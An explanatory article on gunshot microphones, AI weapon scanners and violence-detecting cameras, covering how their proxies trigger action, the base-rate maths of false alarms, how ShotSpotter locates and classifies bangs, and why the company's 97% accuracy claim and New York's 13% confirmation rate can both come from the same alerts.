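# Gunshot sensors, AI weapon scanners and violence-detecting cameras: what happens when a proxy triggers action

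## The detectors, and how a measured sign becomes a reason to act

Automated threat detectors are sensors, joined to software, that pick up signs of weapons or violence and notify someone who can respond. Cities, schools, stadiums and transit agencies use them. The main kinds are microphones that listen for gunfire, walk-through scanners at entrances, and cameras or microphones whose software searches for guns, fights or angry voices. In American schools they are now fairly common. Vilcarino (2026), in *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On*, reported a spring 2026 survey in which 25% of school and district leaders said they had AI camera monitoring for threats or fights. Another 21% had weapon screening of the walk-through kind, and 31% had chemical and acoustic monitors in bathrooms and locker rooms. (The sample was small: 116 district leaders and 41 principals.)

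These devices detect physical signs, such as a loud bang, a metal object of a certain shape, or an arm in the air. Each sign is a proxy, meaning something a system can measure that stands in for what people care about. The devices can't measure a threat directly, because a threat is a person with the means and the intention to hurt someone, and no instrument registers intention. A reading becomes a trigger when a rule or a habit ties an action to it, such as sending a guard to a backpack or a patrol car to a street corner. An alert is the message that carries the reading from the detector or its reviewers to school staff, guards or police.

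A trial on the London Underground is an unusually clear example of a proxy replacing the threat it stands for. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transit authority, ran camera software at one station from October 2022 to September 2023 and wanted it to detect aggression. According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, the team could not pursue this, in part because of the training data such a model needs. It had the software detect raised arms instead, reasoning that people often raise their arms in acts of aggression. But people also raise their arms for harmless reasons, such as waving to a friend. The team found a second use for the sign as well. An employee who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to call a supervisor.

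The other detectors also substitute a measured sign for a threat, but this is easier to overlook because a gun-shaped object seems much closer to a threat than a raised arm does.

### Four kinds of detector

Gunshot microphones sit high up across a neighborhood and record sudden loud sounds, which serve as a proxy for shootings. There are typically 15 to 20 sensors per square mile, according to *Police Technology*, an overview from Illinois's criminal justice research agency, ICJIA. Software works out where the sound came from and whether it resembles gunfire. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, says in its *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* that the system operates in more than 180 cities, that a human reviewer checks the software's result, and that the alert reaches a 911 center or an officer's phone in under 60 seconds. Police usually then drive to the spot.

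Walk-through weapon scanners are sold as doing the job of a metal detector without making people stop and empty their pockets. According to Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Evolv Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of concealed objects. Those properties serve as a proxy for a weapon. The alert goes to a guard at the door. Evolv's *A Modern Approach to Layered Security Screening* describes a tablet that shows the person's picture with a red box around the suspicious spot, which the guard then searches. Police need to come only if the search finds something. Evolv told Undark in early 2026, for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, that its scanners screen 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings.

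Most gun-detecting cameras are ordinary security cameras connected to new software. Omnilert, which makes such software, says its system finds a person, searches near the body for a firearm, and then tracks the object over several frames to check whether it moves like a held gun. The proxy is a gun-like shape near a body, so the system can't detect a pistol in a backpack. Customers choose who receives the alert, such as a principal, a security room or Omnilert's own monitoring team. After someone verifies the alert, a single click can lock doors and notify police. Undark reports that ZeroEyes, a competitor, sends images through its own operations center before police learn of them.

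The last group is cameras and microphones that try to detect violence from movement or tone of voice. VOLT AI sells software meant to detect when a shove turns into a fight. By default, a company reviewer checks each detection before school staff get an alert on their phones. Some schools have bathroom devices that listen for gunshots or calls for help, according to Brookings. An older product uses vocal strain as a proxy for aggression. In *Methodology*, the technical companion to a 2019 ProPublica investigation, Kao and Gillum found that laughter and coughing could set it off, while some screams did not. When staff get alerts like these, an employee usually goes to look first.

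### Why most alerts can be wrong when the detector is good

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 million people walk through scanners and 1 in 100,000 of them carries a gun. The scanners catch 95% of the guns and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. Every person then falls into one of four boxes:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Carries a gun** | Right alert: 95 | Miss: 5 |
| **Carries no gun** | False alarm: 99,999 | Rightly let through: 9,899,901 |

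The base rate is how common real threats are among everything the detector examines, here 100 people in 10 million. A miss is a real threat that the detector fails to report. The false positive rate is the share of *harmless people* who set off an alert, here 1%. Precision is the share of *alerts* that are right, here 95 out of 100,094, or about 1 in 1,050. People often confuse these last two measures because both concern false alarms, but they have different denominators. In this example, 1% of harmless people set off an alert, and 99.9% of alerts are wrong.

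Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, a paper mainly about medical prediction, give the general formula:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot TPR}{p \cdot TPR + (1-p) \cdot FPR}$$

Here *p* is the base rate, *TPR* (the true positive rate) is the share of real threats that the detector catches, and *FPR* is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction represents correct alerts, and the bottom represents all alerts. With the invented numbers, the top is 0.00001 × 0.95, and the bottom is that product plus 0.99999 × 0.01, which is about a thousand times larger.

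When threats are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on how often the detector flags harmless people. If the scanner caught every gun, precision would rise only to about 1 in 1,000. For half of the alerts to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 105,000.

This is also why "accuracy," the share of all verdicts that are correct, is so uninformative. The invented scanner is 99% accurate, but one that never raised an alert would be 99.999% accurate, because 99,999 of every 100,000 people are unarmed. Validation studies of risk tools for courts have a similar gap. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the base-rate argument to "high-risk" flags for violence and observes that the major studies typically report a general measure of how well a tool ranks people, but rarely its precision at the cutoff in use.

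The effect also appeared at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where police ran face recognition on about 170,000 fans. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest, and 2,297 of those flags were wrong, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. Its precision was only 7%, even though it wrongly flagged just over 1% of the crowd.

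The base rate depends on where the detector is used. Scientific American compares a doctor who tests patients at random with one who tests patients who already have a rash and a fever. A positive result is much more likely to be correct for the second doctor's patients. If police put microphones where shootings are frequent, gunshots may make up a sizable share of the loud bangs, but very few students arriving for class carry guns. The 1 in 1,050 figure is made up and isn't an estimate for gunshot microphones or any real scanner.

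A detector's claimed precision depends on whether an alert counts as correct whenever it detects the proxy or only when there is a real threat. At Willesden Green, TfL let supervisors mark an alert as invalid, valid with action required, or valid with no action required. The last option covered cases in which the software had correctly detected the behavior but nothing was wrong, such as an employee entering a restricted area. The station's litter alerts were very accurate at detecting litter, but they annoyed staff so much that the team switched them off.

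Misses are harder still to count, because nobody searches the people whom a scanner lets through.

### Choosing a threshold, and what to do with a doubtful alert

Detection software commonly produces a score, and someone has to set the threshold for raising an alarm. The aggression microphone that Kao and Gillum tested scores each fragment of sound from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm when the score stays above the threshold for long enough. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but causes more false alarms. In one case from the FTC's 2024 complaint against Evolv, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. School officials turned up the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate went to 50%.

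Making a detector stricter also has limits. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyzes a system that flags people who match on enough attributes. Requiring more matches quickly reduces false positives, but at some point the system also starts to miss real targets. Precision approaches 100% only as the number of flags approaches zero, a limit the paper treats as mostly theoretical. Changing the threshold also can't fix a poor proxy. Kao and Gillum point out that tuning their microphone changes how readily the alarm goes off, but not which kinds of sound the software associates with aggression.

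An alert that is nearly always wrong can still be worth having if the response is brief and minor. If each bag search prompted by the invented scanner took 30 seconds, guards would spend nearly nine hours searching about a thousand people for each gun they found. Many schools would accept that, since it resembles the routine at a metal detector, where a beep leads to a second screening and usually to nothing else.

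Bulgakov and Turchin put the trade-off into a cost formula. Rearranged, it implies that acting on an alert pays when

$$\text{precision} > \frac{c_i}{e \cdot c_e}$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of the intervention, *c<sub>e</sub>* the cost of the event, and *e* the chance that the intervention prevents the event when the alert is right. If a search always works, searching on a 1-in-1,050 alert makes sense so long as a gun inside the building is more than about 1,050 times as bad as one needless search. That seems an easy bar to clear.

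The formula assumes that interventions affect only the true positives, apart from what they cost to carry out. That assumption fails if armed police respond instead of the guard, because a drawn gun endangers anyone wrongly flagged. In 2025, police drew guns on a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School near Baltimore after a camera system misidentified a bag of chips as a firearm. At the invented precision, officers would confront about a thousand unarmed people for every armed one. The harm from those encounters belongs in *c<sub>i</sub>*, and it could easily outweigh the benefit.

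Defenders of these systems often compare them to fire alarms. The comparison works for detectors whose alerts lead to a look or a bag check, but much less well for the rest. Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst for the state of Idaho, says in SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that schools get false fire alarms fairly regularly and that this does not mean the system failed. That is reasonable, but a gun alert can send armed officers toward one particular student, while a fire alarm sends everyone outside.

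Even easy checks wear people down. In a school of 1,000 students, the invented scanner would produce ten false alarms every morning and scan a gun about once in a hundred school days. Guards would do around a thousand pointless searches between one real gun and the next. Bulgakov and Turchin warn of this "alarm fatigue," in which people start to ignore alerts that matter.

### The chain from sensor to effect

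Seven links connect the measured sign to any gain in safety: sensor, classifier, threshold, human review, dispatch, conduct on the scene, and effect. The sensor has to be in the right place. When a student opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software was running, but the gun was never in view of the cameras that fed it. The classifier is the software that turns a signal into a score, and the threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, so a borderline case and an obvious one can produce the same alert.

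In human review, a person checks an alert before anyone passes it on or acts on it. If a reviewer for the hypothetical scanner passed on 95% of the correct alerts and only 1% of the false ones, precision would rise from 1 in 1,050 to about 1 in 12. This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's, but a reviewer looking at the same blurry frame may well mistake the same object for a gun.

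At dispatch, someone decides whom to send and what to tell them. An officer who hears "possible camera alert, unconfirmed" will probably arrive in a different state of mind from one who hears "student with a gun", even though the same proxy is behind both messages. Most of the danger to a wrongly flagged person comes from the officers' conduct on the scene, including whether they talk before drawing their guns.

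The effect is whether fewer people get hurt or more of the wounded survive. A system can perform well at every earlier link and still not achieve this. According to Undark, the Antioch student fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so even an instant, correct alert would have left the police almost no time to get there.

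## How a loud sound becomes a gunshot alert

ShotSpotter is a good example of the first steps from sound to alert, because *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021) describes its sensors and software in detail. All eight authors worked for the company and owned part of it. The software locates a bang before classifying it.

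### Picking up the bang

When a gun fires, it releases a burst of hot gas that makes a sharp pulse of pressure called the muzzle blast. On an open range, the pulse lasts about two thousandths of a second. In a city, it reaches a microphone over rooftops, around corners and off walls, and the echoes can keep arriving for several seconds.

Software on each sensor compares the 50 milliseconds before each instant with the 50 milliseconds after it to find the most abrupt jump from quiet to noise. A steady sound produces no jump, however loud it is. If the jump is below a threshold, the software discards the sound. The threshold has to be fairly low because buildings can greatly weaken a muzzle blast before it reaches the microphone. As a result, many other sharp noises also exceed it.

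The sensor analyzes the first quarter of a second of each sound that passes. It measures the total power, how the loudness rises and falls, and the mix of frequencies, then sends these figures and the time of arrival to a central computer. According to SoundThinking's *Overview of Community Privacy Protections* (2026), at least three sensors must detect a gunshot-like sound before the system sends any audio to a reviewer. The strongest signal must also reach 73 decibels, roughly the level of a vacuum cleaner, a cutoff that Calhoun and colleagues call arbitrary.

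### Working out where it came from

The software doesn't know when the gun fired, so it can't tell from one sensor how far the sound traveled. It can compare two sensors, though:

$$d_i - d_j = c\,(t_i - t_j)$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* and *d<sub>j</sub>* are the distances from the gun to sensors *i* and *j*, *t<sub>i</sub>* and *t<sub>j</sub>* are the times at which the sound arrived, and *c* is the speed of sound. Mares (2022), in *Gunshot Detection*, a guide for police, gives that speed as about 343 meters per second at 20°C. If the sound reaches one sensor 0.1 seconds before another, the gun was about 34 meters closer to the first. (On a freezing night sound travels at about 331 meters per second, so the calculation needs the air temperature as well.)

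A single time difference between two sensors fits many locations, which form a curve on a map. A third sensor adds another curve, and the gun should be where the two cross. Sometimes they cross twice, and a fourth sensor is needed to show which crossing is the right one.

Three or four sensors would be enough to locate the gun if every arrival time were right. Echoes are the main source of error, since clock errors amount to only a few centimeters of sound travel. If a building blocked the direct route to one microphone, and the microphone registered only a reflection that took 0.2 seconds longer, the software would place the gun almost 70 meters too far from that microphone. With three sensors, the software could not detect the mistake from the arrival times. With four, it could tell that a time was wrong but not which one. With five or more, it can find the bad time and discard it.

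ShotSpotter's software searches for the largest set of arrival times that match, to within 40 milliseconds, sound traveling from one location along nearly straight paths. This separates direct sounds from echoes, which usually don't fit a common location because each microphone is surrounded by different walls. More sensors therefore help, but when Calhoun and colleagues simulated thinner networks, six participating sensors located 96.3% of incidents to within 15 meters, and adding more made little difference. A very dense network also picks up more construction noise.

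Max (2023), who heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, Illinois, doubts that the method works well in cities. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* argues that sound takes such irregular paths between buildings that the arrival times partly reflect random obstacles. This worry is fair where few microphones have a nearly direct path to the gun. A live-fire test in Pittsburgh in December 2018 suggests that the method can work when many microphones have such a path. Police fired 324 rounds from three handguns at nine places, some next to buildings that produced loud echoes. The system detected all 162 single shots and bursts and located 96.9% of them to within 25 meters.

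But the conditions favored the system. The air was still, the trees had lost their leaves, most buildings nearby had one to three stories, and Pittsburgh had an unusually dense network. The results may not carry over to a windy night among tall buildings. The police also fired only guns, so the test didn't measure how often firecrackers would set off alerts.

Wind can make a gunshot harder to locate or detect. It carries sound along with it, so if the sound takes two seconds to reach a sensor, a wind of 10 meters per second shifts the sensor's apparent position by 20 meters. Software can correct for this if the wind is steady. Wind also bends sound upward on the upwind side of the gun, so sensors there may register nothing, and software can't recover the missing sound. If the remaining sensors all lie on one side of the gun, the location becomes much less certain. Background noise from wind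 and rain can also drown out a shot.

The system measures height least accurately. In Pittsburgh the typical vertical error was 17.8 meters, or several floors of an apartment building. An alert can send police to roughly the right address without indicating which floor to search.

### Telling gunshots from other bangs

IEEE's overview *Gunshot detection systems* lists several features that help separate gunshots from other noises: a very fast rise in sound level (typically under a millisecond), energy spread over a wide range of frequencies, and the way the sound dies away. The number and spacing of the bangs can also help, since a jackhammer keeps a more regular rhythm than most gunfire.

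None of these features is unique to gunshots. A firecracker is a small explosion and also starts abruptly. Max collects reports and testimony about other sounds that ShotSpotter has mistaken for gunfire or could mistake for it, including backfiring cars, nail guns, hammer blows, loud trucks and helicopters. Gunshots also vary a good deal. A muzzle blast is much stronger in some directions than in others, and a shot from behind a row of houses reaches the microphone muffled and full of echoes. The system also estimates height poorly, which makes it harder to distinguish aerial fireworks from gunfire. Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot acoustics at Montana State University, told the Associated Press that some recordings are obviously gunfire, while with others "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot."

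ShotSpotter's classifier converts sound into images before analyzing it. The system takes two seconds of audio from each of the two sensors nearest the calculated location and builds a 19-tile image for each sensor. Some tiles show the sound wave and its frequencies, and others show which sensors detected the sound and how the signal changed with distance. ResNet, a type of image-recognition software, then classifies both images. According to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Respond FAQ* (2021), the switch to images made the system significantly better at distinguishing gunshots from fireworks, construction work and backfires.

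The company combines the two results in a way that minimizes missed gunshots. This lets through more false alarms, which the reviewer has to catch.

Some of the tiles contain the time, the number of recent incidents, and the locations of recent incidents nearby, rather than anything about the sound. Two identical bangs could therefore get different scores on different blocks or at different hours. This makes sense because base rates differ. A bang on the evening of July 4, for example, is more likely to be a firework than the same bang in February. But earlier alerts on a block, including wrong ones, could also affect how the software classifies the next bang there. Max complains that nobody outside the company knows how the algorithm makes its distinctions, so it is hard to say how much these tiles matter.

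The training data have a more basic weakness. Human reviewers supplied the labels, and in the vast majority of cases nobody had shell casings or video to check them against. Calhoun and colleagues expect some of the labels to be wrong. The software has therefore learned to predict what a reviewer would call gunfire, which is a proxy for gunfire, itself a proxy for a shooting. The software and the reviewer are also not independent checks. If reviewers tend to mistake a certain kind of firework for a pistol, the software has probably learned the same mistake.

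### The reviewer and the label

ShotSpotter relied on 911 dispatchers and police to check possible gunshots until 2011, when it added its own reviewers. A reviewer now gets a short clip of the suspected gunfire with one second of sound on either side. The reviewer listens, looks at the shape of the sound wave, and either publishes an alert or dismisses the sound. Calhoun and colleagues say systems of this kind locate a shot 10 to 15 seconds after the gun fires, which leaves about 45 seconds of the company's one-minute target for everything else, including the review.

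Reviewers don't necessarily get every sound. In Washington, D.C., the software began automatically dismissing some sounds, such as likely fireworks and helicopters, in the third quarter of 2019, according to the Metropolitan Police Department's *ShotSpotter Data Explanatory Note and Dictionary* (2024). If one of those sounds was a gunshot, no reviewer could correct the error. But the practice may have varied. In a 2020 murder case in Chicago, a reviewer received a sound that the software had scored as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and relabeled it a gunshot.

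The Washington data label possible gunfire as "single gunshot," "multiple gunshots" or "probable gunfire." Only the last label indicates doubt, and New York's police department asked ShotSpotter not to use it. *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*, published in Manufacturing Business Technology, quotes an internal company document that describes the change as a way to train reviewers to be decisive.

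The request is understandable, since a dispatcher has to decide whether to send a car. But removing the label doesn't make reviewers more certain. A reviewer who thinks a sound is 60% likely to be gunfire must now either send it out as gunfire or not send it at all, and officers can no longer tell from the label whether the reviewer was unsure or heard an obvious burst of shots.

An alert also includes a location, the number of rounds and a recording, and the reviewer can add a note such as "multiple shooters" or "automatic weapon." These notes are interpretations of a sound, but an officer on the way to the scene may easily mistake them for facts.

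A single shooting can also produce several alerts, because the system groups shots that fall close together in time and a long exchange of fire may be split into several groups. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that a single homicide may have three or four alerts, so counting alerts as incidents will overestimate the amount of gunfire.

### What a gunshot sensor cannot observe

ShotSpotter is not meant to detect shots fired indoors, outside the coverage area or from small-caliber weapons, according to Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned. The indoor exclusion is large, because it leaves out a shooting inside a home unless the sound carries to the street.

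Even a perfect detection leaves out most of what police want to know. The microphones can't identify who fired, detect whether a bullet hit anyone, or distinguish an attack from self-defense or from someone firing into the air at a party. A correct alert only means the sound was gunfire, so somebody still has to go and find out what happened. In the Pittsburgh test, officers fired every round into a bullet trap about three meters away, and the system correctly detected gunfire 162 times when nobody was in danger.

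The microphones can pick up more than the system is supposed to use. SoundThinking says that voices never trigger a sensor, because they are neither sharp enough nor loud enough to reach three sensors, and a 2019 audit by New York University's Policing Project judged the risk of voice surveillance to be extremely low. But the sensors contain ordinary microphones and store 30 hours of sound. SoundThinking says that police and prosecutors could once obtain longer recordings for court cases, but that it has since ended this practice. *Gunshot Detection*, a page by the digital rights group EFF, objects that police have turned a device for detecting gunshots into one for listening to conversations. SoundThinking and EFF disagree about how serious the risk is, but both accounts imply that software and company policy, rather than the microphones, restrict the system to bangs.

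### A different design in Phoenix

Phoenix uses a competing system, FireFLY, and its city council renewed the contract in December 2026. Each sensor has a ring of microphones facing in all directions and can pick up a gunshot within about 400 meters, according to *Evaluation of Phoenix Crime Gun Intelligence Center* (2021). Like ShotSpotter, FireFLY locates a sound from the times it reaches several sensors, and it uses machine learning to classify the sound. The Phoenix police own 291 sensors, according to *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026). They move 25 around as needed and keep the rest near two avenues.

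The designs differ most in who reviews the sounds. SoundThinking's employees decide whether a sound was gunfire before the police get an alert. In the Phoenix system described in the 2021 evaluation, the recording went straight to the police dispatch center, where staff checked whether it was a gunshot or something like a backfire. If they thought it was a gunshot, they entered a call for an officer to respond. Because they heard the recording themselves, they could consider any doubt about the sound before sending anyone.

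## How often gunshot alerts are right: the maker's figures and the audits

In June 2024 the office of New York City's comptroller, who audits city agencies, reported that police had confirmed a shooting after 13% of ShotSpotter alerts. The figures from SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, are much more favorable. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted a company spokesperson who put ShotSpotter's accuracy at 97%. SoundThinking also claims a false positive rate of 0.5%.

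All three numbers can come from the same alerts. On most alerts, officers find no evidence that settles whether someone fired a gun. These alerts account for most of the gap between 13% and 97%, because SoundThinking counts them as correct unless the police report a mistake, while the auditors counted them as unconfirmed.

### How the company gets 97%

The 97% depends on complaints from police departments. When a department thinks ShotSpotter has made a mistake, it can tell SoundThinking, which opens a ticket, reviews the incident and decides whether there was an error. The company recognizes four kinds of error: an alert when nobody fired a gun, a gunshot the system detected but dismissed, a gunshot it never detected, and an alert that placed the gun more than 25 meters from its true position. The company can also reject the complaint, or rule that the system doesn't cover that kind of shot,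 such as one fired indoors.

SoundThinking hired consultants to check the results. Edgeworth Analytics covered 2019 and 2020 in its first report. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) added 2021, and a sister firm, Edgeworth Economics, added 2022. The results barely changed from year to year. For 2022, the consultants calculated 97.63% accuracy across 270,367 alerts, with false positives at 0.36%.

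They compared the company's monthly summaries with its underlying records and redid the arithmetic. Their data were the number of alerts, the clients' complaints and the company's rulings on those complaints. They could not tell from these data what had made a sound if no client complained about it.

Edgeworth lists the kinds of error but doesn't print a formula. One that fits the list is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{alerts} - \text{reported false alerts} - \text{reported wrong locations}}{\text{alerts} + \text{reported misses}}$$

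Misses here include both undetected gunshots and those that the software or a reviewer dismissed. Only reported errors count against the system. If officers find nothing and move on without reporting an error, the alert still counts as a success in the numerator. So does an alert that nobody follows up.

The company's "false positive rate" of 0.36% is the share of *alerts* that clients reported as false. It isn't the share of harmless bangs that triggered alerts, which would require a count of all the harmless bangs the system dismissed. If clients reported every false alert, ShotSpotter's precision would be 99.64%, which would be remarkable for any detector.

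The calculation counts a missed shooting only if the police learn about it in some other way, such as a 911 call, and then tell the company. Misses and wrong locations still seem to make up most of the counted errors, since false alerts account for only about 0.36 of the 2.37 percentage points. This would make sense if departments complain mainly when they have evidence of an error, such as a wounded person after a missed shooting, because officers responding to a false alert usually find nothing.

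An independent count of misses in Durham, North Carolina, gave a much worse result. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, a study from Duke University's law school, ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of 52 serious incidents during a one-year pilot. People called 911 about 50 of them. (Some of the 26 without an alert may have been shootings that the system doesn't cover, such as indoor ones.)

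Edgeworth considered whether clients underreport errors. When it removed the tenth of clients that complained least, accuracy for 2019 fell from 97.39% to 96.65%. Accuracy also fell by less than one percentage point when Edgeworth instead assumed that these clients had complained as often as a client at the tenth percentile and that every extra complaint was justified.

These tests would catch a few departments that report false alerts much less often than the rest, but they can't detect underreporting that nearly all departments share. If police everywhere reported one false alert in ten, the true share of false alerts would be 3.6% rather than 0.36%. If they reported one in a hundred, it would be 36%. Removing the tenth of clients that report the least would make little difference in either case, because the remaining clients would be underreporting too.

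### A contract target that ignores false alarms

New York's contract with SoundThinking has an explicit formula, which the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) reproduces:

$$\text{performance rate} = \frac{\text{alerts}}{\text{alerts} + \text{missed incidents} + \text{false negatives}}$$

"Missed incidents" are confirmed outdoor shootings the system didn't detect, and "false negatives" are shootings it detected but dismissed. Since March 2022 the company has had to reach 90%. If it falls short in a borough for at least two months of a quarter, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. For Manhattan this is $23,173, or about 4% of the annual fee.

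ShotSpotter met the target throughout 2022 in every borough but Manhattan, where it fell short in 8 of 12 months. Its worst month there was February, when 105 alerts, 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives gave a rate of 78% (105 divided by 135). SoundThinking blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors. By the first half of 2023, all five boroughs were above 90%.

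False alerts raise this score. If the company had sent Manhattan's police another 165 alerts in February, all for fireworks, the calculation would have been 270 divided by 300, or 90%. The company would have met the target without detecting any more shootings.

Nobody has shown that SoundThinking pads its alerts in this way. But the contract rewards the company for sending alerts about doubtful sounds, and ShotSpotter's software already tends toward false alarms. The target doesn't measure accuracy, but it is sensible, and the police department presumably chose it because a missed shooting can leave someone bleeding in the street.

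The company still calls the contract's performance rate "accuracy". In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) wrote that the contract requires "a 90% accuracy rate" and attached a table of its monthly "accuracy" by borough. The table's figures for Manhattan in January and February 2022, 84% and 78%, match the contract's performance rates for those months.

Whether the company pays for false alerts is also in dispute. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a rebuttal to a police reform group, calls it "absolutely false" that the company has no contractual liability for them. That may be right about contracts elsewhere, but New York's formula has no term for false alerts. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) repeats that the contract carried no penalty for them. The comptroller, Brad Lander, sent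 that renewal back because of procedural flaws, not the audit's findings. By March 2025 the police had renewed the contract for three years at about $21.8 million, according to Payne's *NYPD renews ShotSpotter contract for three years* (2025).

### Eight months of alerts in New York

The auditors used the police department's tracking data to calculate a confirmation rate, the share of alerts for which police later find evidence of a shooting. That evidence could be a firearm, ballistic evidence, video, an eyewitness, a wounded person, an arrest at the scene or a 911 call reporting a shooting.

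| Month | Alerts | Confirmed shootings | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 788 | 161 | 20% |
| September 2022 | 993 | 169 | 17% |
| January 2023 | 1,115 | 129 | 12% |
| February 2023 | 1,074 | 99 | 9% |
| March 2023 | 1,239 | 104 | 8% |
| April 2023 | 1,127 | 144 | 13% |
| May 2023 | 1,041 | 127 | 12% |
| June 2023 | 940 | 122 | 13% |
| **Total** | **8,317** | **1,055** | **13%** |

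The auditors chose July 2022 because ShotSpotter had its lowest contractual performance rate that month, and September because it was the latest month available when they began. After both months gave low confirmation rates, they added the first half of 2023. This selection wasn't random, but it probably didn't distort the result much. Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a public defender organization that wanted the city to drop ShotSpotter, obtained police data on 75,266 alerts from March 2015 to August 2024, of which police had confirmed 16.57%.

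The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) publicized a count of 7,262 alerts, which is the total minus the confirmed shootings. That count combines "unfounded" alerts, which police attributed to something else, such as firecrackers, with "unconfirmed" ones, where they couldn't tell whether the sound was gunfire. In June 2023, the only month that the auditors broke down fully, police had marked 47 alerts (5%) as unfounded and 771 (82%) as unconfirmed.

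Officers spent an average of 20 minutes on each unfounded alert and 32 minutes on each unconfirmed one. That adds up to 426.9 hours in June, or about 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer responded each time and twice as many if two did. The estimate is rough because the recorded closing time isn't always when officers leave. The police also pointed out that officers already on patrol handle the alerts, so nobody comes in on overtime for them. Calling all of these hours waste, as the auditors were inclined to do, assumes that the unconfirmed alerts were false. If someone did fire a gun, spending half an hour looking for casings and victims is ordinary police work.

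The 47 unfounded alerts are harder for the company to explain than the 771 unconfirmed ones. They made up 5% of the month's alerts, about 14 times Edgeworth's national figure of 0.36% for 2022. If June was typical, New York's police would judge more than 560 alerts a year to be unfounded. Edgeworth's figure implies roughly 970 false alerts nationwide, so New York would account for more than half of them with less than 5% of the country's alerts.

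June may have had more false alerts than usual, since fireworks season begins before July 4. But the most likely explanation is that most alerts police consider false never lead to complaints, or that the company doesn't accept the complaints. Boston's records also support this explanation. BDS cites an analysis by the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, in which 16% of alerts there corresponded to fireworks, balloons, backfiring vehicles, construction and similar noises.

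### One thousand alerts, counted both ways

An invented example shows how the same alerts produce all these figures. Suppose that ShotSpotter sends 1,000 alerts, and that somebody who knows the truth can sort them:

| What police find | Gunfire | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a shooting | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Evidence of another cause | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Nothing either way | 470 | 350 | 820 |
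| **Total** | **600** | **400** | **1,000** |

The precision is 60%, because 600 of the 1,000 alerts were for gunfire. But the police see only the right-hand column.

The police know that 50 alerts were false and report 4 of them to the company, along with 2 wrong locations and 20 missed shootings. The company's "false positive rate" is 4 out of 1,000, or 0.4%. Its accuracy is (1,000 − 6) / 1,020, or 97.5%, and its score under New York's contract is 1,000 / 1,020, or 98%. An auditor who divides the 130 confirmed alerts by 1,000 gets a confirmation rate of 13%.

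The precision would fall to 13% if all 820 doubtful alerts were fireworks and rise to 95% if they were all gunfire. None of the other figures would change in either case, so the company's figures and the auditor's figure fit a detector that is nearly always right and one that is usually wrong equally well.

The same limits apply to the real alerts of June 2023. ShotSpotter's precision that month was 13% if every unconfirmed alert was false and 95% if every one was gunfire. Even in the second case, 5% of alerts would be false, ten times the 0.5% that the company claims.

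### Can real shootings leave so little behind?

SoundThinking's main reply is that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence." A revolver keeps its casings until the shooter removes them. Casings from a gun fired inside a car may stay in the car, and some shooters pick up their casings because police can use them to link a gun to other crimes. Most shots hit nobody, wounded people may leave, and witnesses may refuse to talk. New York's police added that most alerts come in the evening or early morning, when officers have little or no access to private cameras. Detectives may eventually find evidence, but the department doesn't track whether unconfirmed alerts are later confirmed as shootings.

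All of this is true, and Lander went beyond his evidence when he called the unconfirmed alerts "false positives" and spoke of officers chasing backfires and construction noise. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* made a similar objection, calling it baseless to treat a missing police report as a measure of accuracy. This is a good argument, but it also counts against Edgeworth's own figure, which treats a missing complaint as a measure of accuracy.

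The real question is how often gunfire leaves evidence that police find. If police rarely confirm a false alert by mistake, then

$$\text{confirmation rate} \approx \text{precision} \times \text{evidence rate}$$

where the evidence rate is the share of correctly detected shootings after which police find something. With a confirmation rate of 13%, a precision of 99.5% would require an evidence rate of about 13%. In other words, police would have to come away with no casing, victim, witness, video or supporting 911 call after 87% of real shootings. If they find something after half of real shootings, the precision is only 26%.

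So the company's explanation has to account for a great deal of missing evidence. It might, since a single shot fired from a moving car at 3 a.m. could easily leave no trace. But in its letter, SoundThinking explains why evidence can be missing and doesn't estimate how often that happens.

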